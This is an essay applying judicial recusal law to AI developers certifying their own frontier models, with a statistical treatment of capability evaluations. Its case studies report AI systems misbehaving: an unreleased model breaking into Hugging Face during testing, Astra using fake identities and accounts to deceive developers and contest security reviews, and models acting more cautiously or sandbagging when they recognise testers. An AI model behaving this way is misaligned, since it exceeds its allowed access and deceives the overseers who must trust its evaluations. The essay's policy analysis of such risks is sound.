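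In *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that Castille should not have taken part. A judge must withdraw if he earlier had "significant, personal involvement as a prosecutor in a critical decision" in the same case. This applied even though other prosecutors had been involved and so much time had passed. In a dissent quoted by JD Supra (2016), Justice Thomas wrote that Castille and another official had approved the decision by signing a document. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* called the new rule narrow.

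Loyalty to a benefactor is the hardest of these interests to define. A West Virginia jury returned a $50 million verdict against the coal company A.T. Massey. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Only $1,000 of this went directly to Benjamin's campaign, according to Mondaq (2009). Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes. He refused three times to step aside, and Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co* (2009) reports that he joined the 3–2 majority that threw out the verdict. In *Caperton v. Massey* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that he should have withdrawn. Although Benjamin stood to gain nothing from the verdict, he arguably owed his seat to the man whose company was appealing.

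### Why the test is the risk of bias

Benjamin had said he found nothing to show he was biased for or against anyone, and he may well have been right. The justices applied a test from *Tumey* without deciding whether he was biased. Under that test, a procedure is unlawful if it "would offer a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to treat one side unfairly.

The main reason for this test is that bias is hard to prove. According to SCOTXblog's *U.S. Supreme Court Finds Constitution Requires Judicial Recusal*, the majority in *Caperton* thought it almost impossible to second-guess a judge's own view of whether he is biased. A biased vote usually looks the same as an honest one, and a judge may not know what moved him. Requiring proof would also force people to accuse a judge of dishonesty, whereas a judge can step aside because of a risk without admitting bias. Taft accepted that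 some mayors would never let $12 affect a verdict, but he thought a fair procedure should not depend on finding "men of the highest honor".

In *Ward*, Ohio proposed a weaker protection, a statute that let defendants remove a prejudiced judge. Justice Brennan answered that if defendants had to show special prejudice in each case, the statute "requires too much and protects too little".

Justice White, joined by Rehnquist, dissented in *Ward*. He argued that the court could strike down the whole system only by assuming that mayors would break their oaths every time, or at least often enough to justify a blanket rule. He would assume neither about Ohio's mayors or similar officials in 16 other states, and preferred to examine each case separately. White was right that the risk test disqualifies many honest people, and nobody in the case had figures on how often mayors convicted the innocent.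 But examining each case separately requires evidence of bias, and bias seldom leaves any. The blanket rule was also easier to justify in *Ward* because Ohio already had other judges who could hear traffic cases. It is harder to defend when a replacement would cost more or know less about the subject.

### When one body may investigate and decide

Regulatory agencies often investigate people, charge them and then decide whether they broke the rules. Duane Larkin, a Michigan doctor who performed abortions at an office in Milwaukee, challenged this arrangement. Wisconsin's medical board, made up of practising physicians, had investigated whether he worked under a false name, let an unlicensed doctor operate and split fees. It then planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A federal court stopped the hearing, ruling that Larkin was entitled to an independent decision-maker.

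In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. White, writing for the court, said that anyone who objects to such an arrangement must overcome "a presumption of honesty and integrity" in the officials. He pointed out that judges issue arrest warrants and then preside over the trials of the same people. A board that finds enough evidence to bring a charge can still change its mind after hearing the other side. White also thought government agencies were too varied for a single rule. Federal law generally bars the staff who investigate a case from helping to decide it, but exempts the heads of the agency.

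Several facts helped the board. Larkin's lawyer had attended the investigative hearings and knew the evidence. It appeared that an employee had gathered that evidence and a state lawyer had presented it, so the board members had not built the case themselves. After losing in the lower court, the board also began assigning each investigation to one member and keeping the others out of it.

White also left limits in place. He listed a financial interest in the outcome among the situations where the risk of bias is too high to tolerate, and he allowed courts to find the same risk in other cases with unusual facts. In a footnote, he distinguished the board from an official who reviews his own earlier decision. Earlier cases had held that when the law requires a review, someone else must conduct it. *Withrow* therefore gives considerable support to a regulator that both accuses and judges, but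 very little to a decision-maker who stands to profit from a particular outcome.

*Williams* may have weakened even that support. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* (2018) argues that the decision raises a substantial question about agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which bring charges and then rule on them. If a prosecutor who approved a charge cannot later judge the case, it is not obvious why an agency head who approved one can. The court did not discuss agencies in *Williams*, so *Withrow* still stands.

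### When no neutral judge exists

Courts also let a biased judge decide when every possible replacement has the same bias. *The Rule of Necessity* (Bayer, 2007) quotes the usual formula, "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges claimed that the government had unconstitutionally reduced their pay. The U.S. Supreme Court decided the case even though every federal judge had a financial interest in the outcome.

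Vermeule doubts that this was necessary, since a court could refuse to hear a case that nobody can judge fairly. He thinks the best justification is that Congress could punish judges through their salaries if judges could not challenge it in court. On that view, keeping courts independent requires accepting some self-interested rulings.

A claim of necessity can be checked by looking at the available alternatives. In *Will*, appointing more federal judges would not have helped, because they would have had the same interest in judicial pay. The argument from necessity is much weaker when a neutral body is missing only because nobody has set one up.

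### Whether later review repairs a biased decision

In *Ward*, Ohio also pointed out that anyone the mayor convicted could have a completely new trial in a county court. The majority rejected this defence too, because the chance of a reversal would not reduce the mayor's incentive to convict, and because defendants are entitled to a neutral judge "in the first instance".

Not every judge has followed this reasoning. In a later Ohio case, *Village of Covington v. Lyle*, Brown wrote that a new trial on appeal removed any danger of prejudice from a mayor's court, which is hard to reconcile with *Ward*. His stronger argument was that the mayor of Covington, unlike the mayor of Monroeville, had no substantial interest in the revenue from fines.

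Later review is more useful when the reviewer can reconsider all the evidence. In *Tumey*, the appeal court could not reweigh the evidence and could overturn the mayor's decision only if it was so clearly wrong that it suggested a mistake, bias or wilful disregard of duty. Someone must also request the review, and it comes too late if the first decision has already caused irreversible harm.

### Vermeule's case against the maxim

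Vermeule calls the maxim a "half-truth". He accepts that impartiality is valuable, but argues that it conflicts with other goods and should often give way to them. Somebody must make the final decision, so taking it away from one interested body may give it to another. For example, many people want independent commissions to draw electoral districts, but politicians create the commissions and can interfere with them. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate removed the chair of that state's commission.

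Neutral judges also cost money. At local tennis tournaments, players in the early rounds decide for themselves whether a ball was in, because the organisers can't afford referees for every match. Each player has some reason to be fair, since the opponent can retaliate on the next close call. Vermeule concedes that this incentive is fragile and that calls become more self-serving towards the end of a match, when the opponent has less time to retaliate.

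His argument from expertise is more serious. People with a stake in a decision often know the most about it and have the strongest reason to learn more. A rule that excludes them may leave the decision to someone who is neutral but understands little. This is the usual defence of agencies like Wisconsin's medical board.

Impartiality can also reduce initiative, which Vermeule calls "energy". The framers of the U.S. Constitution let the President pardon traitors, even though the traitors might be his own accomplices. Alexander Hamilton defended this by arguing that a quick offer of pardon could end a rebellion, and that the chance might pass before a legislature could assemble.

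Vermeule argues that even where self-dealing is a real danger, giving the decision to someone else is only one possible remedy. For example, each house of Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a bare majority to abuse the power. He would add precautions only as long as each new one does more good than harm. He accepts that the maxim is sometimes right, but thinks quoting it is never enough to settle how an institution should work.

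Vermeule is right about that, so a developer's stake in the decision does not by itself show that someone else must decide. But many of his examples concern broad powers, such as drawing districts or setting salaries, where voters and rival institutions can push back. Courts have been much stricter when an official finds the facts of a particular case and would profit from one answer. Vermeule relies on *Withrow*, but that decision kept the rule against financial interests. His strongest counterexample is judges ruling on their own pay, but in those cases every available judge had the same interest.

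The argument from expertise is also weaker for findings of fact. An interested expert can explain what he knows to a neutral decision-maker without having the final say, as a party's experts do when they testify in court. Some knowledge will be lost, because experienced people can't always put what they know into words. But an expert with a stake in the outcome also has a reason not to look hard for evidence against himself, so his greater knowledge may not make his verdict more accurate.

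Take Care's *Trump's Innocence and the Rule of Law* replies to Vermeule differently. It concerns President Trump's dismissal of James Comey, who was leading an investigation as FBI director. A person who clears himself may be deceiving himself, and even if he is innocent, he will convince almost no one who wasn't already on his side. An impartial decision therefore helps an honest party too, because other people have a reason to believe it.

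### How much procedure is enough

American courts weigh costs when they decide how elaborate a procedure must be, in a way Vermeule would recognise. The test comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which Powell wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion ten years before *Ford*. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it believed his disability had ended. He disagreed in writing, but the agency stopped his benefits. He could have had a full hearing later, with back payment if he won, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped.

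Powell weighed three factors. The first is how much the person stands to lose. The second is how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk. The third, weighed against the other two, is the government's interests, including the money and work the safeguard would require. For example, if a hearing costs $1,000 and one in fifty hearings prevents a wrongful decision, the hearings are worthwhile if each wrongful decision would do more than $50,000 of harm. Courts rarely have such numbers, so they estimate.

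Eldridge lost six to two, with Marshall and Brennan dissenting, according to Ballotpedia's *Mathews v. Eldridge*. The government had argued that disability decisions depend mostly on medical evidence, where a witness's honesty matters less, and that these benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. Eldridge could also see his file and answer the agency's reasons before it acted. Still, Powell recognised that back payment might not fully make up for months without money. He reasoned similarly in *Ford*, where he doubted that cross-examination would make findings about sanity more accurate.

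The *Mathews* balance helps decide how much of a hearing someone should get, but it does not replace the rule against interested judges. In *Tumey*, Ohio argued that small communities could afford only judges paid from fees, and Taft rejected the argument even though salaries would have cost more. A cheap, informal procedure can therefore be lawful before a neutral official but unlawful before one with a financial stake.

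The balancing test was designed for cases in which the government takes something from a person who can object, such as Eldridge's benefits or a company's licence. It fits less well when a regulator wrongly approves a dangerous product, because the people the product later injures are usually not part of the case. A court would have to count their safety as part of the government's interest. Wrongly clearing an AI model would be a mistake of this kind.

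## Whether a developer stands where the Governor stood

A developer that judges its own frontier model is in much the same position as Florida's Governor, but the differences are large enough that *Ford* can guide lawmakers without binding any company. The comparison is easiest to test as a numbered argument:

1. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, its developer must restrict it or hold it back.
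2. The developer that wants to release the model also determines whether it has crossed the threshold.
3. A wrong determination may do grave and irreversible harm.
4. The science is uncertain enough for the developer's interest to tilt the determination.
5. A neutral body should therefore make the determination.

Ford's execution in Florida depended on whether he was sane, which was in dispute. The Governor commanded the prosecutors and also decided that question, and psychiatry was inexact enough to give him wide discretion. Only three other justices joined Marshall's objection to this arrangement, and no court has applied the case to AI, so each step in comparing a developer to the Governor needs its own justification.

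### Does crossing a threshold restrict anything?

Florida could not lawfully execute Ford if he was insane, but a developer can usually still release a model that has crossed a threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI deploys a model at the High level only after it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model at the Critical level also requires safeguards during development. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company announced its Critical finding for Astra and the adequacy of the model's safeguards for release at the same time, then released the model two days later. The finding still led OpenAI to delay parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, and at first to let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

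A more serious objection is that these restrictions come largely from the company's own policy. Because the developer can change it, a voluntary safety framework looks a lot like what Frankfurter called mercy, which he thought required no particular procedure. In August 2026, after finding that Astra might be at the Critical level, OpenAI said it would revise its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, as Constantin reported, though it also tightened its safeguards at the same time. The Governor had to apply a test that Florida's legislature had written, and he could not change it.

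O'Connor's opinion suggests a partial answer. She held Florida to its own statute because prisoners could expect the state to obey it, and a developer that publishes a safety framework creates a similar expectation. But that expectation is only a moral claim unless a law or contract makes the promise enforceable. The analogy therefore works best for binding thresholds, since a neutral finding about a voluntary one would achieve little if the developer could then rewrite the policy or ignore the result.

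### The developer's interest in the answer

The Governor gained no money from Ford's death, and Marshall objected only to the Governor's role as head of the prosecution. A developer's interest is financial, which courts treat more strictly. It is closer to the interest of the mayor of Monroeville, whose court supplied a large share of his village's income. Jackson (2026) pointed out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that companies have clear financial reasons to keep the best model on the market. When OpenAI held a model back in September 2026, some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

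A developer also has reasons to be careful. A disaster could ruin its reputation, expose it to lawsuits and harm its own staff. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so the developer would bear only part of the damage from a very large disaster, and its interests only partly match the public's.

What people actually do in this position is a separate question, and the evidence on it points both ways.

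### Boeing employees and the 737 MAX

The best-documented warning comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft, but Good Morning America explained that manufacturers do some of the certification work themselves under a programme required by Congress. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives check on the FAA's behalf whether the company's designs meet federal requirements.

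The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation, traces much of what went wrong to software called MCAS. It could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. On both flights this sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept forcing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

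In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew Boeing had this evidence, but the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA.

In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan not to present MCAS as a new function, because Boeing feared that presenting it as one would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, a representative warned colleagues about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not properly address his concerns, and he did not pass them on to the FAA.

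Boeing's 2016 survey suggests why such people might keep quiet. Of the representatives who responded, 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about what would happen if they reported it. Senior managers on the programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room to remind staff of the schedule. After the aircraft's first flight, Boeing gave its chief project engineer restricted stock options in appreciation of his work.

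The committee accepted that some of the representatives' failures to inform the FAA had not broken the agency's rules. This suggests that a conflict of interest can do harm through what people choose to report and how they describe it, even when nobody falsifies a test.

The case is weaker evidence about how often self-judgment fails. Congress investigated this aircraft because it had crashed, and the committee noted that aviation had become much safer over the previous two decades, when the FAA also delegated work to manufacturers. The FAA made its own mistakes, and its managers sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour, but it could still refuse to certify Boeing's aircraft. If important information failed to reach decision-makers even with that outside check, it could also fail to reach them inside a developer that makes the final decision itself.

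### When developers decided against their own interest

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 protections, before it had determined whether the model needed them. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. Anthropic aimed the safeguards mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They included filters that checked requests and answers in real time, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. Because the weights are a large file, this gave the company more time to notice a thief copying them.

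These protections required extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. They followed from Anthropic's policy at the time, which sensibly required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the relevant threshold, so the company had to be cautious when it was unsure. This is good evidence that a developer can accept real drawbacks before anyone has proved that its model is dangerous.

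But Anthropic still released the model, and it could postpone the determination. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter wondered whether this had let the company avoid technically breaking an earlier commitment. Treating a model as dangerous gives users most of the protection that a formal finding would, but it may not trigger other promises that depend on the finding.

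OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it announced on the 28th that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had done poorly on tests of alignment, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. According to Jackson, it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference. It had also paused training of its most advanced models the previous week.

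OpenAI had made a costly pause before that. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped some training for two weeks in August and spent heavily on more secure research systems, which delayed its frontier research. Some people suspect that such announcements are really advertising for how powerful the models are. Jackson thought this unlikely in September because there were signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems, and that reasoning seems right.

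The decision on GPT-6.1 is still an imperfect test of the analogy. OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, and made no finding that it had crossed a capability threshold. The company also planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the safety failings, so it did not give up its investment in that model.

These decisions refute the claim that a developer will always clear its own model, but they can't show how often developers get the answer wrong. Companies can announce that they held a model back, but a mistaken clearance they haven't noticed goes unreported. A similar difficulty led the U.S. Supreme Court to judge the Ohio mayors by the temptation they faced.

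Outsiders could not check OpenAI's decision either, even though it went against the company's interest. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, also supported it but noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

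### How reversible is a release?

Marshall demanded great care because nobody can undo an execution. Whether a developer can undo a release depends on how it gives people access to the model.

Most leading developers offer their best models as a service, running them on computers they control. The developer can add filters, close accounts or withdraw the model altogether. OpenAI released Astra with monitors that automatically stop activity the user may not have authorized, and it planned to expand access to the advanced cybersecurity functions gradually. A developer that releases a model in stages can discover a mistake early and correct it, which a state can't do with an execution.

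But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Closing an account is too late if someone has already used the model to develop a weapon or break into a hospital's network. Filters also miss some misuse. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relies on further layers of filtering and monitoring to catch the rest.

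Releasing a model's weights is much closer to an execution, because the developer can't recall copies once people have them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* describes open-weight models as systems that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run locally. Users can also remove the safeguards. Theft has the same effect. Anthropic explained that stolen weights could let people use a model without its protections. A release that looks reversible therefore stays that way only if the developer keeps the weights secure.

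A model can cause harm before it is released. One of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during testing, when the company was not monitoring it. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. An honest underestimate was enough to leave the model unmonitored, and people outside the company suffered the consequences.

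The size and probability of the harm also differ from those in *Ford*. A wrongful execution is certain to kill one identifiable person, while a false clearance may harm nobody or thousands. If, for illustration, a false clearance had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to an attack that killed 10,000 people, the expected loss would be ten lives. Nobody knows the real numbers, and critics of AI regulation can reasonably say that the chance may be far smaller. But a low probability is not enough to dismiss the comparison when so many people share the risk.

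A false alarm is easier to reverse than the opposite error in both settings. Florida could execute Ford later if he recovered, and a developer can release a model later if new evidence or better safeguards justify it. The developer may lose customers in the meantime, which is a real loss but not comparable to a death. The argument for a neutral finding is therefore strongest for open weights, and weaker for a closely monitored service that starts with a few vetted users.

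### How uncertainty gives interest room to work

Tests of frontier models rarely show conclusively whether a model is dangerous, and the psychiatric evidence did not show conclusively whether Ford was sane. When the evidence is inconclusive, a person with a stake in the decision can favour one answer without saying anything false. If a test could prove beyond doubt that a model was dangerous, a developer would have to lie to clear the model for release.

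Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that a model has crossed the threshold, *A* the harm from a false alarm, and *C* the harm from a false clearance. Treating the model as dangerous is better when *p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently when *p* > *A* / (*A* + *C*).

Suppose a false clearance would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Someone who counts everybody's losses equally should treat the model as dangerous once the probability that it is dangerous passes 10 per cent. Suppose also that the developer would bear all the harm from a false alarm but only a third of the harm from a false clearance. For the developer, a false clearance is then only three times as bad, so if it acted in its own interest it would wait until the probability passed 25 per cent. If the evidence puts the probability at 15 per cent, the impartial decision-maker would treat the model as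 dangerous and the developer would clear it, even though they agree about the evidence.

The disagreement disappears when the evidence is very good, because a probability near zero or 100 per cent falls on the same side of both cut-offs. Interest matters most when the probability is between these extremes, and it can also affect the probability estimate through decisions about which tests to run, how hard to push the model and how to describe the results. Boeing made a choice of this kind when it described MCAS.

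A neutral body would also have to guess, and it might know less about the model than the developer does. This objection is close to Powell's doubts about courtroom methods. But a neutral body would have less reason to err towards release, and it could learn much of what the developer knows by hearing from the developer.

A stronger objection is that a rule about doubtful cases could correct much of the bias without changing who decides. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this by counting doubt in favour of caution. In the example above, fixing the cut-off at 10 per cent would remove the developer's reason to use 25. But somebody would still have to estimate the probability, or decide what "sufficiently far below" means. A good burden of proof therefore leaves less room for bias, and would help a neutral body too, but it can't remove the conflict of interest while the developer applies it alone.

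### Does it follow that a neutral body should decide?

The first four steps show that the developer is poorly placed to be the sole judge, but not that anyone else would do better. The argument also needs the premise that a neutral body could understand the evidence, act quickly enough and prevent mistakes that outweigh the burdens it imposes. Vermeule's warning applies because taking a decision away from one interested party may hand it to another.

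Governments, an obvious alternative, have interests too. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper published by an Oxford research group, reports whether experts agreed with 98 statements about thresholds. Of the 379 people invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part, from academia, government, business and civil society. Participants generally agreed that several kinds of stakeholder should set thresholds together, and that neither AI companies nor governments should do so alone. They also thought that conflicts of interest could influence the process, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

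The main result is about who writes the threshold, so it isn't direct evidence about who should determine whether a model has crossed one. Two other results are more relevant. The experts wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify, and they saw conflicts of interest as a problem in evaluating thresholds as well as in setting them. Schuett and colleagues cautioned, however, that their questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. The survey is useful evidence that concern about self-judgment is widespread among specialists, but it can't establish that a neutral body would make fewer mistakes.

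A neutral body also does not have to be an ordinary government agency. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency, proposed that Congress authorize a self-regulatory organization that could certify evaluators, set rules and enforce standards. Powell's suggestion of "an impartial officer or board" also leaves open who should serve. For the analogy to hold, the people making the finding should not gain from a particular answer.

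### Where the legal comparison fails

*Ford* limits what a state may do to a prisoner, and the constitutional rules behind it do not bind private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The Due Process Clause also does not generally require a government to protect people from private companies, so a person who feared a new model could not use *Ford* to demand that a neutral decision-maker determine whether it is too dangerous to release.

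If a public body took over the decision, the Constitution would become relevant, but mainly as protection for the developer. The company could insist on fair treatment before the government stopped it from selling its product. The legal claim closest to Ford's might therefore be a developer's complaint that a regulator had refused to read its evidence.

Ford's lawyers wanted the state to find him insane, because that finding would have protected him. A finding that a model is dangerous would protect the public but burden the developer, so the developer wants to avoid it. In the analogy, the developer therefore takes the Governor's place, and the people the model might harm take Ford's. The model has no counterpart of its own in the case, because Ford was both the person examined and the person with the most to lose from a mistake.

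Ford could talk to psychiatrists his lawyers had chosen, but the public can't examine an unreleased model. A rule like Powell's, which let a state demand a substantial showing before any hearing, would defeat most challenges to an AI model, because challengers would need access to the model to gather the evidence that could get them access. So an inquiry would have to begin automatically for the most capable models, or at the request of someone who already had access.

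The prisoner also had lawyers, who found their own psychiatrists and took his case to court. Nobody has the job of representing the people a model might harm. Those people don't know who they are, and each faces too small a risk to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile.

Outside researchers can fill part of this gap, though sometimes after the release decision. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date". In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, Astra had made no attempt to attack the surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 per cent of runs. On September 28, more than three weeks after Astra's release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a test in which Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson reported that Astra created fake identities to deceive software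 developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

Both results may be correct, since the tests were different and the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. But a decision-maker would have wanted to see them together before release. The results concern the model's behaviour more than its abilities, though a determination about abilities could also be made without all the relevant results.

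Powell's reasons for accepting a modest procedure don't apply well to model releases either. Ford's conviction had settled the state's right to execute him, but no earlier proceeding has established that a developer may release a particular model. Powell's presumption that a prisoner was still sane also has no good equivalent for a new frontier model, because the developer has usually trained it to do more than its predecessor could.

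Both differences support requiring more procedure than Powell did. The developer has a stronger claim than a convicted prisoner to a full hearing before anyone restricts its business, and the public has never had a hearing. But a mistaken restriction on a model usually loses the developer money and time, and the *Mathews* test allows a lighter procedure when less is at stake. Powell's doubts about whether lawyers' methods improve a subjective expert judgment also apply here, and they are the best reason to keep any hearing informal.

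### The principle that remains

The argument for a neutral finding can work without *Ford* as legal authority. When a binding restriction depends on a disputed fact, and a mistake could do irreversible harm to people who take no part in the decision, the party that profits from one answer should not have the final say, and someone should present the opposing evidence. This is Marshall's reasoning as a principle of institutional design. The older rule against judging one's own case and what happened at Boeing also support it.

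A legislature could adopt this principle by statute. Developers could also adopt much of it by contract, agreeing in advance to accept an outside body's decision, as companies do with an arbitrator's ruling. In either case, the developer would still run its own tests and could argue for its own reading of the results, but it could no longer settle a dispute alone.

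## What it takes to prove that a dangerous capability is absent

Anyone who takes over the determination from the developer will still find it much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. A model crosses a capability threshold if any combination of instructions, tools, time and money would get it to do something dangerous. Testers can prove that it has crossed the threshold by finding one combination that works, but each failure rules out only the combination they tried.

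### Present, possible or absent

Testers can conclude that a model has a capability, that they cannot rule the capability out, or that the model lacks it. OpenAI reached the first conclusion when it announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws. Anthropic says it can't rule out capabilities at CB-1, the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It said much the same about Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and later released Claude Sonnet 5.5 while "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities".

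Anthropic found that neither Claude Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 crossed CB-2, the higher threshold, but it has become less sure of such findings. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It then restricted access to some advanced biology functions on both models, a precaution that suits a capability a developer can't rule out.

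*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes extra levels between the thresholds, so that outsiders can follow decisions in this grey area. That would help, because "not crossed" covers both a model far below the threshold and one just short of it. But people could dispute each new level too, and finding that a model is below one would still mean finding that a capability is absent.

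### Why a failed test proves little

A model may score low because testers failed to draw out what it can do. Anthropic's science fellows, who helped test Mythos 5.1, found that they needed their specialist knowledge to phrase questions in a way that drew out useful answers. The company wrote that getting the most scientific help out of a model is "challenging and error-prone", even for researchers with long experience of these systems. Better prompts and supporting software partly fixed the weaknesses that Anthropic counted against a CB-2 finding, though the company says gaps in ideas and knowledge remained after persistent effort.

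Scores also depend on the resources a model gets. In one test, Mythos 5.1 had two hours and one million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) to design RNA sequences that would score well on an unknown measurement. In another version, it had 24 hours, two million tokens and graded reports of eight earlier attempts by another model. It improved on every measure, so the two-hour score was not its limit. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique that agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on CB-2, estimated that the human participants in the two-hour test had two to ten times the model's resources. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a discussion from 2024, pointed out that users can also keep trying for months after release and use techniques unknown at the time of testing.

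Even with perfect elicitation, testers would usually measure a substitute for the real task. They can let a model attack a practice network, but they can't let it build a biological weapon to see whether the weapon works. Anthropic says the automatic grading in the test of evading DNA screening may reject some valid approaches and pass some designs that would not produce a working virus, so a score could be too low or too high.

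Anthropic describes the RNA test as "necessary but insufficient". Designing sequences is one step towards designing a dangerous agent, so a model that fails the test probably can't design one, but a model that passes might still fail at other steps. Such a test is good evidence that the capability is absent only while models fail it. Dyno Therapeutics, which helped run the test, had tried it on 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field since 2018, and Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of them. The model also passed the company's mark on a test of predicting which modified virus shells would assemble correctly. These results don't show that Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2, but the two tests can no longer help to show that it doesn't. The finding therefore depends mostly on the opinions of a small number of experts.

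Other tests have lost their usefulness in the same way. Understanding AI describes this happening to MMLU, a general knowledge exam published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent, GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and companies have since stopped reporting the results. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had become less confident that the risk from AI that automates AI research was low, partly because its models had reached the top of its most concrete tests.

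Models may also behave differently under test. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) describes an experiment in which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer supposed employees of AI companies more cautiously. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so testers have lost one way of noticing the problem. A model might also deliberately perform below its real ability, which would make a low score even weaker evidence that a dangerous capability is absent.

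### What 60 failures show

Suppose testers ask a model to complete a dangerous task 60 times and it fails every time. If its chance of success on each attempt is *s*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 failures is (1 − *s*)⁶⁰. This equals 5 per cent when *s* is about 4.9 per cent. A model with a higher success rate would probably have succeeded at least once, so the testers can put a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 5 per cent on *s*. Dividing three by the number of trials gives approximately the same bound.

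A success rate at that bound, 4.9 per cent, would still give a user about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. That many trials are practical when a computer grades each answer in seconds, but not when a biologist has to spend hours on each one. Anthropic ran the RNA test eight times per model. That test has graded scores, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but eight failures on a pass-or-fail test would leave an upper bound of about 31 per cent.

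The calculation is also wrong if the trials share a flaw. Sixty attempts with the same poor instructions are closer to one attempt than to 60. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the testers' method can't bring out the capability at all, and that when it can, a dangerous model succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts. Sixty trials will then miss a dangerous model about 25.1 per cent of the time, and 600 trials will miss it 25 per cent of the time. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the method, so a second team with different techniques would help far more than another 540 trials.

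### How much doubt a clean result leaves

The probability that a model is dangerous depends partly on how likely danger seemed before the test, which statisticians call the prior, so a bound on the success rate isn't enough to calculate it. In another made-up case, the prior is 20 per cent, and the test misses a quarter of dangerous models but never flags a harmless one. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous, and 50 of those pass along with all 800 harmless ones. So 50 of the 850 models that pass, or about 5.9 per cent, are dangerous.

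The test cut the probability of danger from 20 per cent to 5.9 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, the test would have to miss no more than about 4 per cent of dangerous models. Three tests that each missed a quarter of dangerous models could achieve that, but only if their errors were independent. If all three failed for the same reason, such as a model behaving more cautiously whenever it recognised a tester, the probability would stay at 5.9 per cent.

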